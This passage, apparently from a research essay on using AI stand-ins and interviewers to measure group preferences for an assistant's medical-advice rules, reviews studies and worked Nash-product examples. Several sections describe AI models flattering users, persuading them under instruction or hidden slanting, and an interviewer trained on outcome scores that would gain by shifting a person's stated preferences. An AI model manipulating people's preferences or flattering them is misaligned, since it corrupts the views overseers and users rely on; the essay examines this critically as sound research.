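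It is also impossible to ask an incapacitated patient whether a prediction is right. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer that this problem affects relatives' predictions just as much. They recommend testing predictors on people who can still decide and, where possible, on people who are about to lose that ability or have recovered it. They also report that a prototype by Starke and colleagues reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%, which matches or exceeds typical estimates for surrogates. But surrogates scored 68% on one set of scenarios and 78% on another, so only a test on the same questions can show whether the prototype or surrogates are more accurate.

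*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a personalised predictor has no useful role. If the record contains relevant evidence, people can read it directly, with the date and context that fine-tuning would lose. If it doesn't, the model fills the gap with what it learned from other people, possibly in a convincing imitation of the patient's voice. Marchegiani would instead have a program find relevant passages and show them word for word, sorted into those for and against a treatment. Doctors and relatives would then decide what the passages meant.

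This is a strong argument against fluent answers with no visible source. It is weaker where the evidence is relevant but indirect, as it often was in Park and colleagues' transcripts. Someone then has to draw an inference, and giving the same passages to a model and to relatives would show which of them does so better. The two approaches also work well together. If Chloe's stand-in puts general information at 0.7, the organiser could ask for the passages behind that number and, if there are none, treat it as a guess about people in general.

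Both sides of this debate cite the first version of Park and colleagues' study. Earp and colleagues give its accuracy as about 85%, and Marchegiani gives 84%. These figures appear to be relative, since the best prompt in the newer version matched only 72.8% of survey answers.

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported predictors, but many wanted to decide for themselves how to use them. Some feared that hospitals might use the predictors to deny expensive care.

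### What to record from Chloe now

Files kept for other purposes can be a poor guide to what someone wants. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. If Chloe can spare an hour before she leaves, the organiser should use it to collect the following:

1. Her reasons, in her own words, about the subject of the decision. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting views on exercise. The organiser should keep the exact wording, with the date and the question she was answering.
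2. A few answers to lottery questions like the ones Ana answered.
3. Some real choices, such as whether she has ever turned on medical advice in an assistant or paid for it.
4. Judgments on about 20 other possible rules, some of them as choices between a rule and a draw. The organiser should keep a random half of these from the model and use them to test the stand-in.
5. Answers to some of the same questions two weeks later, to measure her test-retest agreement.
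6. Her instructions about which material the stand-in may use, for which decisions, who may correct it and when it should expire.

The expiry date matters because people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. If Chloe can be reached a year later, even briefly, repeating a few of the old questions would show whether the record still matches her views.

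Ten hidden answers are too few to measure how accurate one person's stand-in is. If it gets seven right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 40% to 90%. The organiser would need to combine the results for many people, then compare them with the results of guessing the most common answer for everyone. Testing stand-ins on other people's hidden answers would also help. If a stand-in built from Ben's record predicts Chloe's hidden answers as well as the one built from her own record, her record has not improved the predictions.

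## Standing in for groups known only by description

If Chloe has left no interview, messages or past choices, the organiser may still know a few facts about her, such as that she is a nurse in her thirties who works night shifts. The organiser can put these facts in a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as such a person, and the model then gives utilities for the three rules. The same kind of prompt can stand in for a whole group, such as night-shift nurses, when none of its members took part.

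Using a model to stand in for a group is appealing because people are hard to reach. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by the survey firm Verasight, reports that roughly 0.5–2% of Americans respond to a pollster's calls and texts, and that Gallup has begun to research simulated respondents. A model replies in seconds and never drops out. It will also answer for any group described to it, including groups it has almost no information about.

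### From a list of stakeholders to a decision

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. List the stakeholders, or have a model list them.
2. Write a description of each one.
3. Prompt a model with each description and ask for scores, a ranking or vetoes.
4. Combine the answers with an aggregation rule.

*Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) describes a system that writes several plans for a problem, such as where to build new infrastructure, and has simulated stakeholders rank them. A plan gets more points the higher a stakeholder ranks it, and the system multiplies those points by the stakeholder's influence. The best plans go through to another round of revision. Lark came first among 14 systems on 30 invented scenarios, but the judge was another language model, which scored qualities such as feasibility and clarity, so the result is not evidence that real stakeholders would have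 ranked the plans the same way.

The choice of stakeholders can decide the outcome before anyone writes a description of them. Suppose a model adds "people wary of AI" to Ana's group, and their stand-in gives the same numbers as Ana. Ana's view then counts twice, and refusal wins with a Nash product of 0.12, compared with 0.105 for general information and about 0.06 for tailored advice.

### A stand-in with no influence

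Now suppose Chloe's persona prompt produces 0.8 for both general information and tailored advice, which sounds reasonable for a nurse. If her number for refusal stays at 0.4, the products are as follows.

| Rule for medical questions | Ana | Ben | Chloe, as imputed | Nash product | True product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| General information | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
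| Tailored advice | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

General information wins instead of tailored advice. Neither number is far off (the true ones are 0.7 and 1), and scaling up Chloe's numbers so that her favourite counts as 1 wouldn't change the winner.

Chloe's two utilities are equal, so they multiply both products by the same amount, and the choice between them depends only on Ana and Ben. Any other equal pair would give the same winner. For tailored advice to win, her utility for general information has to be less than five sixths of her utility for tailored advice. A stand-in therefore has to get the gap between her utilities roughly right, and a job title and an age are little evidence of it.

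### Right on average, but too much alike

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters. However, the simulated answers varied less than real people's, and slight rewording of the prompt changed their distribution.

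A correct average is enough for a utilitarian sum but not for the Nash rule, which multiplies people's values. Suppose two nurses both value general information at 0.5, but one values tailored advice at 1 and the other at 0.1. The product is 0.25 for general information and 0.1 for tailored advice, so general information wins. A persona prompt that captures the average nurse perfectly would give both of them 0.55 for tailored advice, for a product of about 0.30, and tailored advice would win. Replacing different positive numbers with their average always raises the product, so stand-ins that are too alike make divisive options look better than they are.

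Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, call this loss of variety "flattening". They compared four language models with 3,200 human participants, using 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They asked open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. For every identity and nearly every measure of variety, the models' answers were more alike than people's. When they sorted answers into five categories, 100 responses from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three.

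Wang and colleagues trace this lack of variety to training, which rewards a model for producing the most likely text. Asking a model to answer as the same persona 100 times therefore doesn't reproduce the range of views in a group. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, doesn't reproduce it either, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

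An organiser can get more varied answers by changing the personas. Wang and colleagues found that random personal details, such as a cat's name and a favourite meal, usually produced a wider range of answers than race or gender did. But the organiser would be inventing that variety and would still not know how many nurses hold each view.

### How outsiders see a group

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models answer more like members of a group or like outsiders imagining how a member would answer. They collected both kinds of answers from people and compared each model's output with them on six measures of similarity. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity on the question about life in America. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary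 people.

On political questions, the models were closer to the imitations in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 of 48 for women, but only 15 of 48 for White people. The problem didn't appear in narrower tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive. It seems to arise mostly when a question concerns a group's own experience or politics, which is often when an organiser most wants to hear from the group.

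In one such error, GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, wrote that it might see immigration differently because it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. A likely cause is that online text rarely states who wrote it, and text that mentions blindness may well come from a sighted person writing about blind people. Similarly, a model answering as a nurse might raise the concern that patients will stop seeing doctors, because people expect nurses to say that, while Chloe mainly wants quick answers at three in the morning.

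Typical names sometimes worked better than group labels. When the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre, answers generated for Black men and women usually came closer to those of real people in these groups, but still didn't fully match them. Names helped less for White men and women.

These were models from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect newer ones to have the same limitations as long as developers train them on the same kind of text in the same way, but make no claim about other kinds of training.

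### Simulated voters in Zurich

In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) tested stand-ins in an actual collective choice. In an earlier online experiment, 180 university students had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible projects in Zurich. The researchers had GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 each cast 180 votes on the same projects.

The researchers first told the models only that they were voting as university students in Zurich. GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, especially those for bicycles, but the real students didn't. The researchers then wrote personas from each student's survey answers, including their district, their interest in nature, culture and transport, and how much cost mattered to them. These details are far more relevant to the vote than age or gender, so this is close to the best case for a persona prompt.

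Adding personas brought GPT-4's votes closer to the students'. When everyone had to pick five projects, GPT-4 and the matching student shared a little over two picks on average, up from about one and a half without personas. Random picks would share about one. The project ranking from GPT-4's votes also came closer to the students' ranking, with the correlation rising from 0.39 to 0.54.

But GPT-4 followed the descriptions too literally. Real students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category and spread the rest more widely, while the simulated students stuck more closely to both. Yang and colleagues suggest that real voters also consider the interests of others. If Chloe's description says that she values convenience, her stand-in may give little weight to anything else.

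The simulated voters were also too uniform. When allowed to approve any number of projects, the students approved anywhere from two to all 24, while GPT-4's simulated voters mostly approved about five. Reversing the projects' identification numbers noticeably changed the collective result, but each simulated voter still gave convincing reasons for its choices, so an organiser who read only the reasons would not have noticed the effect.

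### Where people disagree

A model's judgments may be least useful when a group's members disagree, which is when the group most needs bargaining. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Scores from language models and reward models matched human ratings less well on items where people's preferences differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the common assumption that everyone shares a single standard of quality.

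Good average performance is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can stand in for Ana's group, as it was with digital twins. Even without a stand-in for Chloe, we can tell that she would like the assistant to be accurate.

Such errors are also hard to catch by asking a second model. Jiang and colleagues found that different models often write strikingly similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases, so their agreement may reflect similar training. In other tasks, models disagree widely. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine openly available models which of 300 airports travellers of various ages and education levels would fly to. When asked repeatedly, each model quickly settled on its own favourites, which overlapped little with those of other models. Even different sizes of Llama differed by 0.36–0.50 on a scale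 where 0 means identical, while changing the traveller or the context in the prompt shifted a model's answers by only 0.13–0.33.

Repeating the question therefore shows only how stable one model's answers are. Comparing several models is more useful, because if two disagree about Chloe, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is less informative, since the models could all be wrong in the same way.

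### Do newer models do better?

The best evidence on a current model comes from the study by Park and colleagues, which used Claude Opus 5.5. Given only a demographic description, the model did barely better than predicting the most common answer for everyone. It did much better when given an interview, so it could use good information, but the description provided little of it.

In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff compared a representative sample of 2,000 US adults with a matching simulated sample, using questions submitted by other survey researchers. They report that the simulated sample failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political questions. According to the Futurism journalist Al-Sibai, six OpenAI models also performed poorly in an earlier comparison of 1,500 real and 1,500 simulated respondents. Both comparisons come from Verasight,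 whose business is surveying real people and which therefore has an interest in the result, but their findings agree in direction with Park and colleagues' figures.

### Role-playing agents in hospital planning

Some planners want stand-ins to discuss a decision before settling on numbers. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested this on appointment scheduling at an imaginary clinic. Three agents, all running on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, played an intake worker concerned with timely access for patients, a provider concerned with workload and a scheduler concerned with using the clinic's capacity. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, providers' overtime and providers' idle time from 1 to 9.

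The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's scores, and in another they also exchanged arguments. For comparison, a formula moved each agent's scores 35% of the way towards the group's average in every round.

Boresta and colleagues checked whether each agent still gave more weight to its own role's concern than the other two did. Three agents and four descriptions of conditions at the clinic made 12 cases.

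| Stage | Own concern clearly weighted more | Unclear | Clearly weighted less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The formula has a perfect record because it brings the scores closer together but can't change their order. The result is no evidence that averaging finds the right weights, but it does show how much of that order was lost in the discussions. When the clinic faced a lot of overtime, the agents ended up further apart than they had started, so they weren't simply compromising, and their differences no longer followed their roles. They also responded less to the facts. An increase in projected overtime raised their overtime scores by an average of 2.5 points before discussion and by only 1.0 to 1.3 points afterwards.

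In a second experiment, agents chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department. One plan in each pair had shorter waits, and the other needed fewer opening hours at a minor injuries unit. The agents saw every pair in both orders. Depending on the role, a 9-billion-parameter model picked the same plan both times for only 19–26% of pairs, and a 27-billion-parameter model did so for 29–61%. Both strongly favoured whichever plan came first. In six of 30 extra tests, the smaller model picked a plan that was worse in both respects, each time when that plan came first, while the larger model never did.

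These are small models, and a leading one might do better. Boresta and colleagues also didn't compare the agents with real patients or staff, so even a consistent agent could have had the wrong priorities. Still, the experiments suggest that an organiser should collect each stand-in's numbers separately, show the options in both orders, and leave the compromise to the aggregation rule.

### Simulated stakeholders with a veto

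Simulated stakeholders can also help to train a model. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, use them to make models less likely to side with whoever is asking for advice. Their method, PlurPO, works as follows:

1. A user describes a conflict or asks for advice. A fixed copy of the model lists the other people affected and keeps the three most relevant. For a user who wants AI to write their reviews of conference papers, it keeps the papers' authors, the person overseeing the reviews and the user's partner.
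2. The model in training writes ten possible replies.
3. The fixed copy decides whether each reply supports the user or pushes back. It then judges whether this would be acceptable to each of the three stakeholders and to the user. Any of them can veto a reply.
4. The model learns to prefer replies that everyone accepts to replies that someone vetoes.

In tests on four model families, support for users who said they intended to do harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. When the top-rated reply on a Reddit forum had found the user at fault, the models sided with the user 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. On the same forum's posts, the main model tested also became more likely to blame users who had done nothing wrong. During training, models sometimes began to reply as if they were one of the stakeholders, complaining of hurt feelings, and needed another round of training to stop.

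Nobody asked the real partners or colleagues what they would have vetoed. Hatgis-Kessell et al. acknowledge that the simulated stakeholders may reflect stereotypes, and they measured success mainly against the judgments of people outside the conflict. That is reasonable for their purpose, because a false veto is only one training example among many, and human judgments can show whether the training worked overall.

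A group making a single decision has no such protection. Under the Nash rule, a veto works like a utility of zero, so one mistaken veto from Chloe's stand-in would eliminate tailored advice no matter how much Ben wanted it. A veto also doesn't show how much someone prefers one acceptable option to another, which Ana's group needs to know.

### Parties who can never be asked

Some people are missing from a model's training data but could still answer for themselves. Wang and colleagues mention the 37% of the world's population who have never used the internet, and cultures that pass on knowledge more through speech than writing. Prompting a model to answer as one of these people is a poor substitute for visiting them and asking.

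Nobody can interview a hen or a person who will be born in 2100. A language model's training data contains nothing written by either, only what others have written about them. When a model answers in the first person as a member of such a group, it can only apply a theory of the group's interests, however vivid the answer is.

Suppose a village cooperative is choosing between an indoor barn and free range for its hens, and wants the hens' interests to count. A model might score the barn higher if welfare means freedom from pain and disease, because the barn protects hens from predators and some infections, but it would probably score free range higher if welfare means being able to forage and roam. If the cooperative simply prompts the model to answer as a hen, it leaves the choice between these theories of welfare to the model, and the prompt doesn't require the model to disclose which one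 it used.

Animals' behaviour can provide some evidence of how much they care. Researchers can observe which surroundings hens choose and how hard they will work to reach them, and a model could summarise the findings. But this wouldn't show how to weigh a hen's gain against a farmer's. Researchers can't observe the behaviour of future people before the decision is made.

The Nash rule also depends on what each party would get without an agreement, but a decision about housing or energy can affect who is born, and it is unclear what utility to give someone who would otherwise never exist. The organiser must also decide how many times to count the absent party. Future people may outweigh everyone present if each counts as much as a living person, but if they share a single stand-in, together they count for no more than Ben. A model will supply numbers for all of this if asked, but those numbers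 would be moral assumptions rather than measurements.

The organiser should therefore write down the theory and the weights first, and ask the model only to apply them. Repeating the calculation with other theories that members take seriously would show whether the choice of theory changes the result. If the barn wins under one theory and free range under another, the members themselves have to choose between the theories.

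## How the interviewer can change the preferences it measures

An organiser who can talk to Ana doesn't have to guess what she wants, but the conversation may change it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people's preferences between two bets often depended on how they were asked. Many chose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, yet put a higher price on the second bet.

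Ana may likewise have formed her 0.25 during the interview. This becomes a problem if a different, equally competent interviewer would have left her at 0.20, because the group's rule then depends on which model the organiser used.

An interviewer can also change what people say without changing what they want. The Irish Times reports that in a long-running British survey of working life, 14% of people told a face-to-face interviewer in 2024 that they were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% in a parallel online survey. Francis Green, who works on the survey, found signs of "social esteem bias", meaning that people sometimes gave more positive answers when speaking to another person.

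### Topics, follow-ups, praise and summaries

The choice of topics and examples can influence Ana before she has said anything. If the model opens with a story about someone who was hospitalised after following a chatbot's advice, she will have that story in mind when she reaches the lottery questions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of framing on 336 people deciding whether to change US defence spending. Some talked to a neutral chatbot and others to one of two chatbots that framed the issue in terms of particular values. The framed chatbots significantly changed people's budget choices compared with the neutral one, without false claims or open partisanship. The study covered only one policy, though.

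Follow-up questions can also be leading. "Wouldn't it worry you if the assistant got a dose wrong?" invites a different answer from "What would you think of tailored advice?" There seem to be no experiments that vary only how leading the follow-up questions are. The nearest evidence is *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), in which 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed, or gave a balanced view. Of the people whose chatbot always disagreed, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the one that always agreed. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and arguing is a cruder form of influence than a leading question. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the study also can't show how many of the 31% would have changed their minds without one.

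Agreement and praise are harder to notice. If Ana says she distrusts medical software and the model calls this a wise concern, she may come to hold that view more firmly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, people read an AI's response to an invented dispute. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight rounds. Models that affirmed what people had done left them less willing to repair the conflict than models that didn't. The affirming model in the live conversations endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so an organiser who uses a commercial model could get a similar interviewer without intending to.

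Conversation can also make people less certain of their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 could reduce their certainty about their political attitudes but not increase it. Certainty differs from preference intensity, since Ana could be quite sure that she minds something only a little. But if an interview makes people less certain, their lottery answers may move toward the middle. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, lists the effects of affirmation and small talk among the open questions.

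Finally, the model may write a summary that is more articulate than anything Ana said. She mentions that she would rather not get medical advice from software, and the model writes that she believes medicine should be left to accountable professionals. She approves the sentence because it reads well, even though it turns her mild dislike into a principle. People approve such proposals easily, as respondents in the NORC experiment did when a model suggested categories.

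### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

The best evidence on how a model's suggested wording affects people's opinions is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with GPT-3, a model from 2020. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one of these groups that social media is good, and to the other that it is bad.

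People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, which are small effects by the usual standards.

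Even when the assistant contradicted their own views, only 30% of people said its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% thought it had influenced their argument. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole effect, partly because the assistant influenced people's posts from the first sentence instead of gradually. They suggest that people without firm attitudes may infer their opinion from their own behaviour, in this case what they have just written. If so, approving a summary could affect Ana's later answers even if the summary contains nothing new.

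### Chatbots told to persuade

Much larger experiments have measured how much a model can change people's minds when it is used to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models talked to UK adults about 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in all. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

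A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Giving models a person's initial opinion and reasons, or training them on such details, added less than half a point on average. This is mildly reassuring, because an interviewer learns a great deal about the person it talks to. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

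Preferences people have already formed may be harder to move. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Most people had probably thought more about that choice than Ana had about medical rules for an assistant.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released June 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a chat about a neutral topic, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, people could donate to a charity from a £1 bonus,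 and a model raised donations by 14.7 pence more than professional fundraisers did.

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. When they could send only messages of about 50 words, at human speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did only as well as debaters who had received extra coaching. An interviewer that asks short questions and asserts few facts therefore lacks much of what made these models persuasive. But the coached debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so a model that is trying to persuade can still do so with short messages.

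Most of the change was temporary. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a group made its decision on the day of the interview, such an effect would be at its strongest.

### Models with no instruction to persuade

Researchers told the models in both sets of persuasion experiments to change people's minds, and Jakesch and colleagues deliberately slanted theirs. Those results show what a badly instructed interviewer could do, but not what one told to be neutral does.

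*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether an interviewer changes the preferences it measures. In the study, 1,523 people in the US considered proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned each person to talk to a model told to argue one side, a model told only to stay on topic and behave naturally, a neutral model, or no model. The models that argued a side moved attitudes by more than 10 points relative to the natural conversations. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, and the results were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would matter.

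This is good evidence that an ordinary model doesn't pull everybody toward its own political leaning. It is weaker evidence about interviews, because the models chatted with people about politics and didn't try to find out how much anyone cared. The test also measured movement toward each model's position, so if a model made some people more favourable and others less, the changes would largely cancel out. An organiser who wants to know Ana's utility needs to know about changes in either direction.

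Other work does find unintended influence. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) reports that popular chatbots' summaries of historical events, produced in answer to simple questions, shifted readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes the shifts as subtle and reports that they could occur even when the summaries were accurate. A summary of someone's own views may work differently, since the person can compare it with what they meant.

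Asking people whether the interviewer was fair can't establish whether it changed their preferences. Wuttke and colleagues report that participants in the German migration interviews rated the model as impartial, but in Jakesch and colleagues' study, more than half of the people who disagreed with the slanted assistant found its suggestions balanced and reasonable. There seems to be no published experiment that measures preferences before and after an interview with a model told to be neutral and compares the change with that from a fixed questionnaire.

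### Distortion or reflection

Some changes are welcome. Suppose Ana is told during the interview that the assistant checks every answer about medicines against a pharmacist's database, and her utility for tailored advice rises from 0.25 to 0.40. If what she was told is true and relevant, the later number is probably the better one.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of the difficulty. They define influence by comparison with what would have happened without the system:

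P(course of the person's preferences | system) ≠ P(course of the person's preferences | no system)

where P is the probability of each way the preferences might develop. Any interview that makes people think counts as influence under this definition, so it can't separate good influence from bad. For that, someone has to decide which version of the person should judge the result.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this now, but he would be glad of it afterwards. A system that aims to satisfy his preferences at each moment will convert him, because his later approval soon outweighs his initial objection. If the system instead counts only his initial preferences, and he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, he can never grow out of it, because the system will keep leading him back. Carroll and colleagues compare eight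 such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

One of the cautious ones is still a helpful test. They call a system's behaviour unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(system) ≥ EU_θ(no system) for every θ

where θ is a state of mind the person could reach and EU_θ is how good they would expect the outcome to be, judged from that state. In Ana's case, both the Ana who starts the interview and the Ana who finishes it would have to be at least as happy with the interview as without it. The fact about the database probably passes. The hospital story might not, because the Ana who sat down to be interviewed would object to hearing only alarming examples. When the two versions disagree completely, as Bob's do, only leaving the person alone may pass.

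An organiser can approximate this test by asking Ana beforehand what kinds of influence she would accept, such as corrections of fact or the other members' reasons. Afterwards, the organiser can show her where her answers changed and ask whether she stands by the changes. Someone else also has to check the facts that the interviewer supplies, because Ana may feel that she has learned something even when they are false. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that the persuader had made things up. False claims were also associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as true ones were.

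The interviewer's training can also give it a reason to change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained to satisfy people's future preferences have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. If the organiser trained the interviewer to produce a high Nash product, the interviewer could double the product for tailored advice by persuading Ana to raise her value for it from 0.25 to 0.50, without improving the rule. Ben and Chloe already value that rule at 1, so the interviewer would have a reason to persuade only Ana. Training a model on people's ratings of an interview has a similar drawback, because flattery may raise the ratings.

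### How to test for an interviewer effect

A group of three is too small for this test, so the organiser would have to run it on several hundred people who face a similar decision.

1. Randomly assign people to a fixed questionnaire or to one of at least two interviewer models. The models should have the same instructions and the same list of topics. A further group could get a deliberately slanted interviewer, to show that the test can detect influence when there is some.
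2. Give half of each group the lottery questions before the interview as well as after it. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions in advance, because stating a view can commit people to it. They asked people afterwards to recall their earlier opinion, but the assistant had shifted those recollections too. Asking only half makes it possible to measure both the change and any effect of the early questions.
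3. Reverse the order of topics and options for a random half of each group.
4. Collect the final answers on a plain form, with the same wording for everyone and no model present. This reduces the chance that people are just being polite to the interviewer.
5. Repeat the form some weeks later, and then interview people again with a different model.

The effect of an interviewer is then

interviewer effect = average change with the interviewer − average change with the questionnaire

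The subtraction removes ordinary changes of mind, such as those caused by the news, thinking the matter over, or answering the same question twice.

### An example with 600 people

Suppose 600 people answer the lottery question about tailored advice before and after, with 200 in each group. The figures are invented.

| Group | Before | After | Average change | Typical size of individual changes | Four weeks later |
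|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.02 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

(The typical size is the standard deviation of the changes.) People's utilities rose by 0.02 in the questionnaire group, which had no interviewer, so the effect is +0.06 for model A and −0.03 for model B. Without that group, the organiser would attribute a rise of 0.08 to model A and conclude that model B had changed almost nothing. With groups of this size, each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.03, so model A's effect is clear, but model B's could just about be chance. The difference of 0.09 between the two models is well outside its margin of error of 0.04, so the choice of model affects the utilities being measured.

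Individual changes tell the organiser more about model B. People who filled in the questionnaire typically changed by 0.12, and those who talked to model B by 0.20. If the interviewer's effect on a person is unrelated to their ordinary change of mind, the interviewer's own contribution is

√(0.20² − 0.12²) = 0.16

Model B thus barely changes the average but moves many people substantially up or down. If Ana's utility for tailored advice fell by more than 0.04, her group's decision would change.

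The reversed order may explain some of this. Suppose the half of model B's group who discussed risks first ended at 0.44, and the half who discussed benefits first ended at 0.54. The organiser could then repeat the test, with the model mentioning both risks and benefits before going into detail on either.

After four weeks, model A's effect has shrunk from 0.06 to 0.02, which is within the margin of error. This doesn't prove the original change was a distortion, since people also forget good reasons. To find out, the organiser could remind some participants of the accurate facts from the interview, without the model's framing or praise, and see whether their utilities rise again.

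The organiser can ask Ana the lottery question about tailored advice on a form before the interview and again a few days after it. If one answer is above 0.21 and the other below, the organiser should show her both, along with the part of the transcript where her view seems to have changed, and let her decide which answer counts.

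## When people exaggerate how much they care

Ana can also deliberately distort the numbers herself. If she conveys her true utility of 0.25 for tailored advice, that rule wins and she gets only 0.25. If she conveys 0.15 instead, the Nash product for tailored advice falls to 0.15, and general information wins with 0.21. Her true utility is then 0.5, while Ben's utility drops from 1 to 0.6 and Chloe's from 1 to 0.7.

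Ana's favourite rule already counts as 1, so she can't claim to like it more. Under the Nash rule, exaggerating means making the alternatives sound worse than they are. Ben can do the same by understating how much he values general information. In the table, the products are calculated from what the members convey, and the last three columns show what the result is really worth to them.

| What the members convey | Refuse | General | Tailored | Result | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
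|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.25 | Tailored | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana puts tailored at 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.15 | General | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Ana puts tailored at 0.15, Ben puts general at 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | Tailored | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana puts tailored at 0.10, Ben puts general at 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.10 | Refuse | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Ana and Ben each put everything but their favourite at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

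In the third row, Ben's exaggeration cancels Ana's. In the fourth, both exaggerate more, and Ben makes general information look so bad that refusal, the rule he likes least, wins. He would have got 0.6 by being honest. In the last row, Ana and Ben both claim that only their favourite is any better than having no assistant. Every product is zero, so there is no agreement and nobody gets the assistant. Compared with honesty, Ana loses 0.25, and Ben and Chloe each lose 1, even though Chloe told the truth throughout.

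### What the impossibility results rule out

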